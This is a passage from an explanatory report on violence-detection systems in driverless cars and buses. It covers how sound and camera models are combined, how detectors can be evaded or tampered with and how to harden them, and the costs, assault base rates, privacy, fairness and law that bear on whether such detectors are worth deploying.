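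To protect privacy, this detector sends the operator only the label, not a recording. But the microphone still picks up conversations, and passengers have to trust the software to discard them. Staff are supposed to confirm each alert on video, which they cannot do when a coat covers the camera. An operator could let staff open a live audio call in that case, but this would reduce passengers' privacy somewhat.

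Adding sensors does not help detect violence that none of them can pick up. *Optical Flow-Aware-Based Multi-Modal Fusion Network for Violence Detection* combines sound, colour video and movement to detect violence in general footage. It does less well on abuse, which often shows no obvious violence in any of the three.

### A sensor that the software never consults

Some designs save computing power by using a second sensor only when the first leaves doubt. *Streamlining Action Recognition in Autonomous Shared Vehicles with an Audiovisual Cascade Strategy* (Pinto, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) tested such a cascade on 490 videos of one or two people in the back seat of a car. The models classified two-second samples as normal use of the car, normal interaction or violence.

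A small sound model runs first and gives a probability for each class. If the probability of the most likely class exceeds a threshold, the software returns that class without running the much larger video model. Otherwise, the video model also runs, and a third model combines the two results.

| Design | Accuracy | Average time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 64.1% | 8.3 ms |
| Video only | 61.9% | 77.2 ms |
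| Both, always | 66.6% | 85.9 ms |
| Sound first, video if in doubt | 68.9% | 58.7 ms |

The cascade was faster and slightly more accurate than running both models every time. But with the threshold at 0.8, it did not use the camera for 35% of samples. On a harder task with 42 kinds of action, the most accurate version had a threshold of 0.3 and did not use the camera for 74% of samples.

Pinto and colleagues did not test attacks, but their design has a weakness. An attacker who makes the cabin sound normal, perhaps by playing a recording of cheerful conversation, could cause the sound model to classify it as "normal" with high confidence. The software would then not analyse the video, even though the camera might have a perfect view of the assault. A quiet assault could have the same result without any deception. The Minho prototype's head count creates a similar problem.

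The safest rule would let the sound model raise an alert by itself but never let it dismiss a clip. This would remove almost all the saving in processing time, because nearly every clip from a real ride is normal. Running the video model on a random quarter of the clips that the cascade would skip would keep more of that saving. If an assault filled ten clips and the attacker fooled the sound model on all of them, the video model would still analyse at least one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94). On the figures in the table, this would raise the average time from 58.7 to about 65.5 milliseconds. Analysing one clip may not be enough to recognise the violence, so an operator might want to check more than a quarter of the skipped clips.

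### Should one sensor be enough to raise an alert?

When both models always run, the operator has to decide how to combine their outputs. The example that introduced recall and precision had 10,000 clips, 100 of which show violence. The camera model catches 90 of those and raises 99 false alarms. Suppose a sound model catches 70 and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless clips, and that the two models' errors are independent.

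| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Misses if a coat covers the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10 | 99 | 48% | 100 |
| Sound alone | 30 | 198 | 26% | 30 |
| Either raises an alert | 3 | 295 | 25% | 30 |
| Both must agree | 37 | 2 | 97% | 100 |

The "either" rule misses an assault only when both models miss it, which happens in 3% of assaults (0.10 × 0.30). But it produces three times as many false alarms as the camera alone. At two minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about 13 hours to check all the alerts from the "either" rule, compared with about 6 for the camera alone and 2 for the "both" rule.

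The "both" rule nearly eliminates false alarms but makes evasion easier. If an operator adds a microphone and requires both sensors to agree, an attacker can hide an assault by defeating either one. The rule is also weaker against hoaxes than the table suggests, since two people pretending to fight can easily shout as well.

In practice, the two sensors' errors are correlated. A quiet assault can escape both and noisy horseplay can set off both, so the "either" rule would miss more than 3 assaults and the "both" rule would raise more than 2 false alarms. A sensible compromise is to send every alert to a reviewer, with those raised by both sensors at the front of the queue. Neither rule should trigger an automatic call to the police.

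### Proving that the video is genuine and current

Authentication can stop an intruder from replacing the video between the camera and the model. The camera and the vehicle's computer share a secret key. For each frame, the camera calculates a short code:

tag = MAC(key, frame, counter)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can practically predict without the key. The camera computes a tag for each frame, and the computer repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the tags differ. Changing a single pixel changes the tag, so the computer rejects any frame that an attacker perturbs after the camera has computed its tag.

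The counter rises by one with every frame. A recording of an earlier ride has valid tags but old numbers, so the computer rejects it. The computer can also send the camera a new random number at the start of each ride and require it in every tag. A time limit on each frame catches video that arrives late.

Computing the tags adds little delay if the camera has suitable circuits, but a cheap camera may lack them. Uncompressed colour video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames a second is about 187 megabytes per second. The manufacturer also has to give every camera its own key, replace keys during repairs and keep them from anyone who buys a used part. If the whole fleet shared one key, someone who extracted it from a single camera could forge video for all of them.

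Authentication shows only that the video came from the camera. Footage of a coat, a dazzling lamp or a staged fight still has valid tags. A picture striped by radio interference also has a valid tag if the interference reaches the image sensor before the camera computes the tag.

The vehicle therefore also needs to check what the picture shows. A frozen feed is easy to recognise in raw video because sensor noise makes each frame slightly different from the last, even in an empty cabin. Software can detect a covered lens by looking for fixed features, such as headrests and door frames, and raising a warning when most of them disappear. An infrared lamp in the cabin helps at night and in tunnels by keeping the seats visible to an uncovered camera.

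These checks need very little computing power, but passengers will set them off by accident. Suppose a fleet provides 20,000 rides a day and something innocent blocks the camera for more than ten seconds on 1% of them. Staff would have 200 cases a day to review, which would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each. An automatic announcement asking passengers to clear the camera could resolve many of these without staff.

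### Protecting the model and its settings

With signed updates, the developer signs each new version of the software with a private key, and the vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key before installing it. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature. The vehicle should repeat the check whenever it starts. It should also refuse versions older than the one it has, because an attacker might otherwise reinstall a genuine old version with a known flaw. The signature has to cover the alert threshold as well as the model.

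Signing adds almost no delay to a ride, but it slows urgent changes because someone has to review and sign them. It cannot stop an insider who is allowed to sign, though requiring two people to approve each version makes the insider's task harder. It also does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer would sign the poisoned model without knowing about the backdoor. Releasing each version to a few vehicles first limits the damage from a bad update.

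A daily test can catch tampering that gets past the signature check. While the vehicle is parked, the test runs a recording of a staged assault through the model and confirms that an alert reaches the operator. This takes a few seconds and uses no footage of passengers. The operator should change the recording often, or an intruder could alter the system so that it still raises an alert for that clip but misses real assaults. The test would still not reveal a backdoor unless the recording contained the trigger.

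### When the vehicle can no longer see

A vehicle with a blocked camera should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that its passengers are safe. But stopping immediately could leave a victim alone with an attacker at the roadside, and it would let anyone stop the car by covering the camera with a coat.

The safest time to deal with a blocked camera is before the ride, because nobody is stranded if the vehicle stays where it is. At pick-up, the vehicle can ask the passengers to clear the camera and can wait until they do. During a ride, it can ask again and rely on its other sensors. If the picture does not return within perhaps 20 seconds, a member of staff can speak to the passengers. If nobody answers, or someone sounds distressed, the vehicle can drive to a nearby place with people and light, stop and unlock the doors. Every step takes time that an attacker can use, so a scream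 or a press of the panic button should bring in staff immediately.

Staff cannot help a vehicle that has lost its connection, so this case needs a different plan. The vehicle can send the operator a short authenticated message every few seconds, so that a missing message serves as a warning. The operator can avoid false alarms in tunnels by comparing the vehicle's last position with a map of places that have no signal. While disconnected, the vehicle can keep running its own detector and, if the detector raises an alert, drive to a safe place that has a signal. This requires an onboard computer powerful enough to run the model without the operator's servers.

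### Checking before calling the police

A human reviewer is the main protection against false alarms, deliberate or not. The reviewer needs footage from the seconds before the alert as well as the live picture, because a struggle can look the same whether it began as a joke or a robbery. At Kenwood High School, an alert that had been rejected still reached officers by another route. Allowing staff to call the police only through the reviewer prevents this.

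The reviewer can often settle a doubtful case by speaking to the passengers, for example by saying, "Our camera shows something that looks like a gun. Please put it on the floor." A teenager with a toy can then clear up the misunderstanding, and if the gun is real, having it on the floor makes the car safer for everyone. But speaking also warns an attacker, who may force a victim to say that everything is fine. The reviewer should therefore keep watching after a reassuring answer, and the operator could also send the rider a silent question by phone.

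The response has to depend on how serious the danger looks and how sure the reviewer is, so speaking first is the wrong choice when someone is plainly being stabbed.

| What the reviewer finds | Response | Cost if the reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Play-fighting, and everyone seems relaxed | Watch a little longer without speaking | A real assault continues |
| A struggle that is hard to interpret | Speak to the passengers and ask each of them to answer | An intrusion, or a warning to an attacker |
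| A request for help, or no answer after a struggle | Drive to a safe place, stay on the line and call for help | A disrupted ride and a needless call |
| Clear violence, or someone threatening a person with an apparent weapon | Call the police at once while speaking to the passengers if it is safe | Armed police confront innocent people |

Even a quick conversation can take half a minute, and a reviewer with a queue of alerts may take much longer to begin. Review also reduces passengers' privacy, because each false alarm lets a stranger watch them. An operator can limit this by opening the video only after an alert and recording which employee watched it.

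A reviewer who calls the police should tell them what is uncertain. "Two teenagers, one holding what may be a toy gun, both answering us calmly" should lead to a different response from "armed passengers". The reviewer should also give the vehicle's position and say whether the doors are locked.

### A panic button that does not depend on the model

A panic button works even when the detector misses an assault, whether through an attack on the detector or an ordinary error. Passengers can also use it to report things that no camera would show, such as a whispered threat. It needs its own wiring and, ideally, its own mobile connection, so that a fault in the detector's computer does not disable the button too.

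The operator also has to answer button presses regardless of the detector's score. If software put presses with a low violence score at the back of the queue, an attacker who fooled the detector would also delay the response to the button.

If the detector misses one assault in five and the victim presses the panic button in half of those cases, the share of assaults that raise no alert falls from 20% to 10%. The real benefit may be smaller, because holding down a victim's arms can both keep them from the button and make the violence quiet enough for the detector to miss. A button within reach of every seat and another in the rider's phone app would give the victim more chances to call for help.

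Children and luggage will press buttons by accident, and a hoaxer can press one on purpose. Requiring a two-second hold prevents some accidental presses but makes the button harder to use in a struggle. Accepting a short press and letting a reviewer speak to the people in the cabin is probably better.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak attack, such as one that targets only the highest score in each video. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the defence and has adapted to it. Operators cannot count on the defence staying secret, since an attacker may buy a used unit or get help from an insider.

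Nafez and colleagues tested FrameShield with several attacks they had not used in training. On UCF-Crime, it scored 78.7% under PGD, but 72.1% under AutoAttack and 71.5% under A³, two stronger automated attacks. On ShanghaiTech, an attack that limited the total change to the video, rather than the change to each pixel value, lowered the score from 87.1% to 70.4% at the loosest limit tested. FrameShield still performed far better than the undefended detectors, but testing with PGD alone would have overstated its strength.

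For a vehicle, the testers should know the sensors' positions, the alert threshold and the rule for combining sensors, and then try the easiest attack first. They would try to raise the sound model's confidence if the system is a cascade, or defeat whichever sensor is easier if both must agree. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that a defence designed for one kind of attack or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance, so testers should repeat the trials in every cabin layout the operator uses.

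They should also count missed incidents per trip instead of missed frames or clips. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 fights of ten clips each, and both catch 900 of the 1,000 clips, a clip recall of 90%. One misses a single clip in every fight, so it still raises an alert for all 100. The other misses all ten clips of ten quiet fights, so ten victims get no help. The same report should give the number of false alarms per 1,000 ordinary trips and the time from the first blow to the first human response.

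Such tests are expensive because each trial needs actors, a vehicle and staff, and a few trials prove little. If a detector catches all of 30 independent staged assaults, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 assaults with no misses. Even when the detector raises the right alert, a passenger can be left waiting while the alert sits in a queue, so some trials should also run through the real review team without warning, with the police told in advance.

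## How should the risks be weighed against the benefits?

A detector that an attacker can fool may still be worth having. A vehicle with the detector should be compared with the same vehicle without it: a car or bus that records video and has a panic button, and whose operator answers when someone presses it. Requiring the detector to be perfect would set a standard that almost no vehicle safety device meets.

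An attack that only makes the detector miss violence can eliminate its benefit, but cannot by itself leave passengers worse off than they would be without it. The detector can harm passengers directly, for example by sending armed police to an innocent person. It can also harm them by replacing better protection, for example if an operator installs it and then cuts the staff who answer the panic button.

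### A fleet that provides a million trips

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet makes 1,000,000 trips and 10 of them involve violence. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and one false alarm per 1,000 trips would find 9 of the 10 incidents and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

Now suppose that 20% of offenders try to evade the detector and half of them succeed. Recall falls to

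0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81

and the detector finds about 8 incidents instead of 9. That matters a great deal to the additional victim, but the detector still finds most of the violence.

Hoaxers add 200 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewers need about 40 hours to check every alert, which is manageable for a million trips. Suppose reviewers pass 2% of the accidental false alarms to the police, and 20% of the hoaxes, because a staged fight looks more convincing than a passenger putting on a coat. The police then respond needlessly 60 times.

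The operator would have learned of some of the same incidents without the detector. If somebody presses the panic button in time in half the incidents, the detector adds only about 4 to the 5 that the operator would already have known about. The gain may be even smaller, since the button and the detector can fail in the same assaults.

### Putting a value on each outcome

Whether 4 extra incidents justify 60 needless police responses depends on how much harm each involves. The net benefit is

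V × u × r × H − A × (c + p × D) − I × (c + q × D) − S

The first term is the harm that the detector helps prevent. The next two are the losses from accidental and induced false alarms, and S covers everything else, including equipment and lost privacy. The table explains the symbols and shows how far each input can change, with the others held fixed, before the net benefit reaches zero.

| Input, per million trips | Symbol | Value | Net benefit is zero at |
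|---|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents | V | 10 | 8.2 |
| Share in which nobody presses the button in time | u | 50% | 41% |
| Recall, allowing for evasion | r | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Harm prevented per extra incident found | H | $50,000 | $41,000 |
| Accidental false alarms | A | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of accidental false alarms that reach the police | p | 2% | 3.8% |
| Induced false alarms | I | 200 | 290 |
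| Share of induced false alarms that reach the police | q | 20% | 29% |
| Cost of reviewing a false alarm | c | $5 | $35 |
| Harm done by a needless police response | D | $2,000 | $2,600 |
| All other costs | S | $40,000 | $76,500 |

With these values, the detector prevents $202,500 of harm and costs $166,000, for a net benefit of $36,500. Without any attacks, the net benefit would be $140,000. Evasion accounts for $22,500 of the difference and hoaxes for $81,000. An operator with these numbers should therefore worry more about hoaxes than evasion, although most research on attacks concerns evasion. Evasion alone would make the detector harmful only if more than half of offenders attempted it, at the same rate of success.

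Human review affects the net benefit more than any other factor. If the operator sent the police to all 1,200 false alarms, the net benefit would become a loss of about $2.2 million, even without counting the cost to the police of attending real alarms.

The net benefit can also become a net harm if the system displaces existing protection. Suppose the operator cuts the staff who answer the panic button, so that help arrives too late in some of the 5 incidents that passengers report themselves. If help is too late in about 15% of them, the harm cancels out the net benefit. An operator might not notice this loss, since it amounts to less than one incident in a million trips.

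The value of S is the hardest to defend because it puts a price on privacy, here 4 cents a trip. If passengers would pay another 4 cents a trip on average not to have software analyse their behaviour, the detector is no longer worthwhile.

### How common violence is on real rides

This calculation depends heavily on the number of violent incidents, but there is no good figure for it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no federal requirement to collect data on assaults in taxis and ride-hailing cars (*Rideshare and Taxi Safety*, 2026). It concluded that the available sources do not give a complete picture even when combined.

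The largest counts come from Uber and Lyft, which use a shared list of 21 categories of sexual assault and misconduct. The five most serious range from non-consensual kissing to rape. Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* lists 2,717 reports in these categories across more than 1.8 billion trips. The table compares this with broader counts. Lyft's rates are estimates based on trip numbers implied by the percentages in GAO's report.

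| What the count includes | Years | Reports | Per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, deaths from physical assault | 2021–22 | 36 | 0.02 |
| Uber, five most serious kinds of sexual assault | 2021–22 | 2,717 | 1.5 |
| Lyft, five most serious kinds of sexual assault | 2021–22 | 1,752 | About 1.8 |
| Lyft, all categories of sexual assault | 2021–22 | 8,472 | About 8.5 |
| Uber, all sexual assault and misconduct | 2017–22 | 400,181 | 64 |

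The last figure became public in August 2025, when The New York Times reported on sealed court records. Congresswoman Debbie Dingell (2026) pointed out in a letter to Uber's chief executive that it works out at one report every eight minutes. Uber had published 12,522 reports for the same six years. Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* describes a July 2026 complaint in which three pension funds accuse Uber's executives of deliberately minimising the numbers.

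In *Uber's record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, replied that the vast majority of the 400,000 reports were about less serious and non-physical behaviour, such as flirting, staring or comments on someone's appearance. Most of the reports had not gone through the checks Uber applies to its published figures. According to Jezebel, she told The New York Times that about 75% were "less serious". Even if that is right, roughly 100,000 reports remain, or 16 per million trips, eight times the rate Uber had published for those years.

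Lyft's figures partly support Uber's explanation. In May 2026, Lyft published 75,693 further reports for 2021 and 2022, and about nine in ten concerned misconduct such as leering, indecent exposure or verbal threats. But the remaining assaults outnumbered those in the five most serious categories by almost four to one.

None of these counts includes physical assaults that the victim survived, because neither company publishes them. Police data allow a rough estimate. GAO found 372 physical and 52 sexual assaults connected with taxis and ride-hailing cars in Los Angeles from 2021 to 2023, or about seven to one. If the same ratio applied to Uber's 1.5 serious sexual assaults per million trips, the total would be about 12 violent incidents per million. Chicago's ratio of about ten to one would give 16. Both totals are close to the 10 in the example, but they support it only weakly, because the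 police figures include threats and stalking, officers do not always record that an assault involved a taxi or ride-hailing car, and many victims of sexual violence never go to the police.

Not every report is accurate, either. Uber takes no position on whether any of the incidents in its safety reports happened, and Nilles says that some people file false reports to get a refund. Robotaxi passengers would have the same reason to stage a hoax if the operator automatically refunded every ride interrupted by an alert.

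### What changes when there is no driver

These rates come from cars with drivers. In Uber's report, 68% of the serious sexual assault reports were against drivers, 31% were against riders and about 1% were against someone else. A driverless car removes the reports against drivers and many of those against riders, since the alleged victim of a rider is often the driver. The reports against riders and others come to at most 0.5 per million trips. The number with a passenger as the victim must be lower, but Uber does not say by how much.

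Physical violence follows a similar pattern. In the Los Angeles data, ride-hailing drivers were the victims of 249 physical assaults and the suspects in 95. The police codes GAO used have no category for one passenger attacking another, which is the main kind of violence a detector in a robotaxi would look for.

Removing the driver is itself a safety measure, so its benefit should not be counted as a benefit of the detector. The New York Times' *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* reports that incidents were 12 times more likely when a driver already had reports of sexual misconduct. A robotaxi company has no drivers to suspend, but it can act on repeated complaints about a rider without installing a detector.

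The driver is also a witness, and a violent partner or a drunken stranger may behave better because someone is listening. Without a driver, violence between passengers could become more common, particularly if strangers share a ride, but no published figures show by how much. Cursor's *AI tackles sex, drugs, and violence in the back seat* (2026) raises the question of who watches passengers once the driver has gone, and introduces research by Pavlo Bazilinskyy at Eindhoven University of Technology on using AI to prevent or deal with such situations.

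In the example, whether the detector is worthwhile depends on this rate. If it were 2 incidents per million trips instead of 10, the detector would prevent about $40,500 of harm. After the other costs, that would leave only $500 to cover all the false alarms. The detector would break even only if each extra incident it found prevented about $205,000 of harm. Many people would think preventing a rape is worth at least that much, but a detector trained on fights is less likely to detect one.

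The kind of violence also affects recall. If half of the incidents were quiet assaults that the detector caught 40% of the time, and the other half were fights that it caught 90% of the time, its overall recall would be 0.65. That is below the break-even point in the table, even if nobody tries to evade the detector.

Of the 36 people killed in physical assaults connected with Uber, 61% were drivers, and in nearly half of the deaths the accused was neither the rider nor the driver. Someone who attacks from outside the car may appear on a cabin camera too late for a reviewer to help.

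### What field trials have measured

The example assumes one false alarm per 1,000 trips. The most detailed public trial of a violence detector in a vehicle suggests that this rate would be hard to achieve. *Real-Time Violent Action Detection in Urban Buses Environment* (Gallo, 2026) describes a system with six ceiling cameras and an onboard computer, tested on a 13-metre city bus with a local transport operator. Trained actors pushed, grabbed and threatened each other among people behaving as ordinary passengers. Over 53 trials, the system had an accuracy of 86.4%, a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.84.

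That precision would be lower in normal service, where violence is far rarer. The system classified a three-second window of video every second. If all three figures come from the same set of windows, about 40% of the windows showed violence, and the system wrongly flagged about 10% of the peaceful ones.

A 20-minute trip contains about 1,200 such windows from a single camera. If each flagged window raised an alert, the system could flag no more than about one peaceful window in 1.2 million to keep false alarms to one per 1,000 trips. An ordinary journey is easier to classify than a trial full of arguments, and requiring several high scores in a row would remove many errors. But the trial does not show that the system could cut the rate of false flags from one in ten to one in a million.

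Gallo's results also show where errors are likely. The system gave one staged fight a violence score of 0.91 from a camera about 3 metres away and 0.69 from about 6 metres, but labelled it harmless from about 9 metres. Distance should be less of a problem in a car, where everyone sits close to the camera. Many of the false alarms came from passengers holding an overhead support, putting on a jacket or making wide gestures.

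The dissertation defines two measures that would be more useful to an operator: the share of violent events with at least one correct alert, and the delay before that alert. It gives no overall figure for either from the trials, reporting only that the system detected most events within a few seconds when a camera was fairly close.

Two better-known public trials provide even less evidence about violence. For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed police and transport operators to test software that analysed video for eight kinds of event, including abandoned bags, weapons and dangerous crowding, but not fights. The official evaluation found that performance varied considerably with the type of event and the location. Transport for London tested several kinds of detection at Willesden Green Underground station in 2022 and 2023, but had too few examples of aggression to train the software to recognise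 it. The software looked for raised arms instead, a poor substitute, as Gallo's passengers with their jackets suggest.

Operators therefore have no measured false-alarm rate from normal service. An operator could measure it by running the detector for several months without sending alerts to staff or police, and having reviewers check a sample of what it flags. At one false alarm per 1,000 trips, 100,000 trips would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The same trial would probably include only one violent incident, so it would provide almost no information about recall.

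### Deterrence and displacement

The example does not count any assaults that the detector deters by making offenders fear getting caught. There is evidence that cameras have this effect. GAO cites a 2013 study by Menendez and colleagues, which found that cities that required security cameras in taxis had a threefold reduction in driver homicides compared with cities that did not.

However, that study concerns cameras, which the vehicle in the comparison already has. A detector adds deterrence only if offenders believe that someone will intervene during the assault, not just watch the video later. The study also measured killings of drivers, which are often connected with robbery. Someone who plans to rob a driver has more time to think about a camera than a passenger who loses their temper.

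The opposing argument is that deterrence may only move violence elsewhere. An abusive partner who holds back in the car because of a camera can wait until the couple get home. The operator could then honestly report fewer assaults even though the victim was no safer. A fall in assaults on board therefore doesn't show that assaults have fallen overall.

This argument is weaker against stopping an assault that has already begun, because the victim gets help then, whatever the offender does later. Some violence also depends on opportunity, as when a robber finds a stranger alone in a shared car, and may not happen elsewhere if that opportunity disappears. There appears to be no evidence of how much deterrence a detector adds to a recording camera, so an operator should leave that added deterrence out of the calculation, as the example does.

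### A false sense of security

Passengers who know that the car watches for violence may think they do not need to protect themselves. They might not press the panic button, or might share a ride with someone they would otherwise have avoided.

The example suggests that, if the detector works well, people no longer using the button is a smaller problem than it seems. Without the detector, help comes in 5 of the 10 incidents. With the detector and normal use of the button, help comes in about 9. If the detector made everyone stop using the button, help would still come in about 8.

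The result depends on recall. If the detector found only 40% of real incidents and nobody used the button, help would come in 4 cases, and passengers would be worse off than without the detector. An operator that doesn't know its detector's recall on real assaults can't rule this out.

The effect on people's choice of rides is harder to calculate and could be worse, because it increases the number of violent incidents rather than reducing the response to them. The best protection is for the operator to be honest about the system's limits. A notice that says "This car may not notice if you are in danger. Press the button if you need help" is less appealing than a promise of constant AI protection, but it gives passengers the right idea of what to do.

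### Secrecy and outside testing

Operators have some good reasons to keep details of a detector private. An attacker who knew the alert threshold, the position of every sensor and the rule for combining their readings could plan an evasion more easily. Incident data can also mislead people if a company publishes it before checking it. Uber told GAO that it needed to finish its quality checks before releasing newer figures, and it expects to publish its next safety report by the end of 2026.

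The case for openness is that people outside the company cannot otherwise tell whether the detector does more good than harm. The answer depends heavily on the base rate, which the public still lacks. Uber wrote in its own safety report that "Secrecy doesn't make anyone safer", but Uber, Lyft and HopSkipDrive, which specialises in transport for children, all declined to give GAO unpublished assault data for 2023 to 2025.

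Regulators do not always solve the problem. California's ride-hailing regulator voted in August 2025 to release safety data on Uber and Lyft but had not released it by the following June (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn’t*). A San Francisco transport leader was still asking for information on assaults and collisions that October (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

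The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because an operator can publish its results without revealing its settings. The results would include false alarms per 1,000 trips, the number of calls to the police, how many of those calls proved mistaken and how many assaults the detector missed. An attacker could not learn from these figures how to hide a punch, so keeping them secret mainly protects the operator from criticism. Outside testers can examine the settings, including the threshold and the sensor rules, under a confidentiality agreement.

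### Privacy

The privacy dispute is partly about what a robotaxi resembles. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at the University of Toronto, told NPR that monitoring its cabin is like a taxi driver watching passengers in the mirror. On this view, passengers have never had much privacy in a taxi, and some supervision is reasonable. The argument is stronger for violence than for most other behaviour, because a passenger who is being attacked may be unable to ask for help.

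Unlike a driver's glance, an in-car camera can leave a recording that the police or a hacker could obtain. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at MIT, doubts that passengers know how a company will use the data, and challenges the idea that they need to be monitored at all. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says that being alone in a car makes people think it is private. Passengers may therefore talk or behave as they would at home, even though the car has more cameras than a taxi.

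Governments can also ask for the data. Google reported receiving nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 across all its platforms, including Waymo, and disclosing some information in more than 80% of cases. NPR does not say how many requests concerned Waymo, so these figures show only that such requests are routine for its parent company.

How much the detector reduces passengers' privacy depends on the recording system it joins. If staff can already open live video from every cabin, automatic analysis reduces it relatively little further. False alarms would lead a stranger to watch about 1,200 rides in a million. The change is much greater if the vehicle would otherwise keep its recordings locked. For example, Uber encrypts the video that drivers record through its app and cannot view it unless the driver submits it with a safety report. Adding a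 detector with human review to such a system would give staff access to video of passengers who had reported nothing.

An operator can reduce the loss of privacy by analysing video inside the vehicle, deleting it soon afterwards and sending only alerts, as Gallo's system largely does. This protects passengers whose rides raise no alert. It does not help someone whose animated storytelling triggers a false alert and lets a reviewer see into the cabin, or someone who objects to software judging their behaviour. Consent is more meaningful when a passenger could have chosen an equally convenient ride without a detector than when they only clicked through an app's terms.

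### Who gets the false alarms

An average of one false alarm per 1,000 trips can hide large differences between passengers. Suppose one group takes 10% of trips and sets off false alarms three times as often per trip as everyone else. That group would account for 25% of the false alarms. If reviewers treated every case alike, it would also face 25% of the needless police responses. The harm would be even more uneven if officers treated that group more harshly.

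No one has published a comparison of error rates between groups for an in-vehicle violence detector, but there are good reasons to look for differences. The detector on Gallo's bus reacted to wide arm movements, so people who use sign language might set off more alarms than people who speak. People with involuntary movements, or parents restraining an upset child, might do so too. Models can also perform differently across skin tones and types of clothing if the training footage contains only a few actors.

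The strongest reply is that people are biased too. A remote worker who watches cabins at random may look longer at teenagers or at passengers of a particular race, and a driver may judge a passenger threatening before the passenger has done anything. A violence model at least applies the same threshold to everyone, and researchers can measure its errors on thousands of clips. However, equal thresholds do not guarantee equal error rates, and human reviewers still decide what happens after each alert. In Baltimore County, the software made a mistake, and a person then made the contested decision.

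Once the system is in use, an operator would need about 24,000 trips from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's false-alarm rate was 2 per 1,000 trips and the other's was 1 per 1,000. It would also have to know which group each passenger belonged to, which creates a privacy problem. Testing the system before launch on harmless scenes staged by a wide range of volunteers avoids that problem, and can include groups too small to measure clearly in service.

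### What the law requires

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess cyber risks before a vehicle is approved. It applies in the European Union, Japan and several other places, but not in the United States. Carmakers must show that they manage these risks throughout the vehicle's life, and must monitor for attacks and respond to them after it goes on sale. The regulation would cover tampering with a factory-fitted detector's software or video feed. It probably doesn't cover someone hanging a coat over the lens or staging a fight, because neither is a cyberattack. A detector that an operator adds later may also fall outside the manufacturer's approval.

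In California, companies that carry passengers in driverless cars must give the state's Public Utilities Commission a passenger safety plan. Under rules adopted in 2020, the plan must explain how the company will limit risks to passengers travelling without a driver and respond when they are in danger. It does not have to include a violence detector, but if a company relies on one, the plan would be a sensible place to state the detector's measured recall, its false-alarm rate and what happens when the camera has no clear view.

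It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act treats in-vehicle violence detectors as high-risk, which would bring duties on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention detecting violence, but it includes systems that infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise emergency calls, and certain systems used by or for the police. A model that only recognises punches may fall outside all three categories, but a model is more likely to qualify if it labels a passenger "angry" or if its alerts determine how quickly an ambulance comes.

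If a detector is built into a vehicle as a safety component, the Act leaves most requirements to the law on vehicle approval. Operators have some time to find out which rules apply, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.
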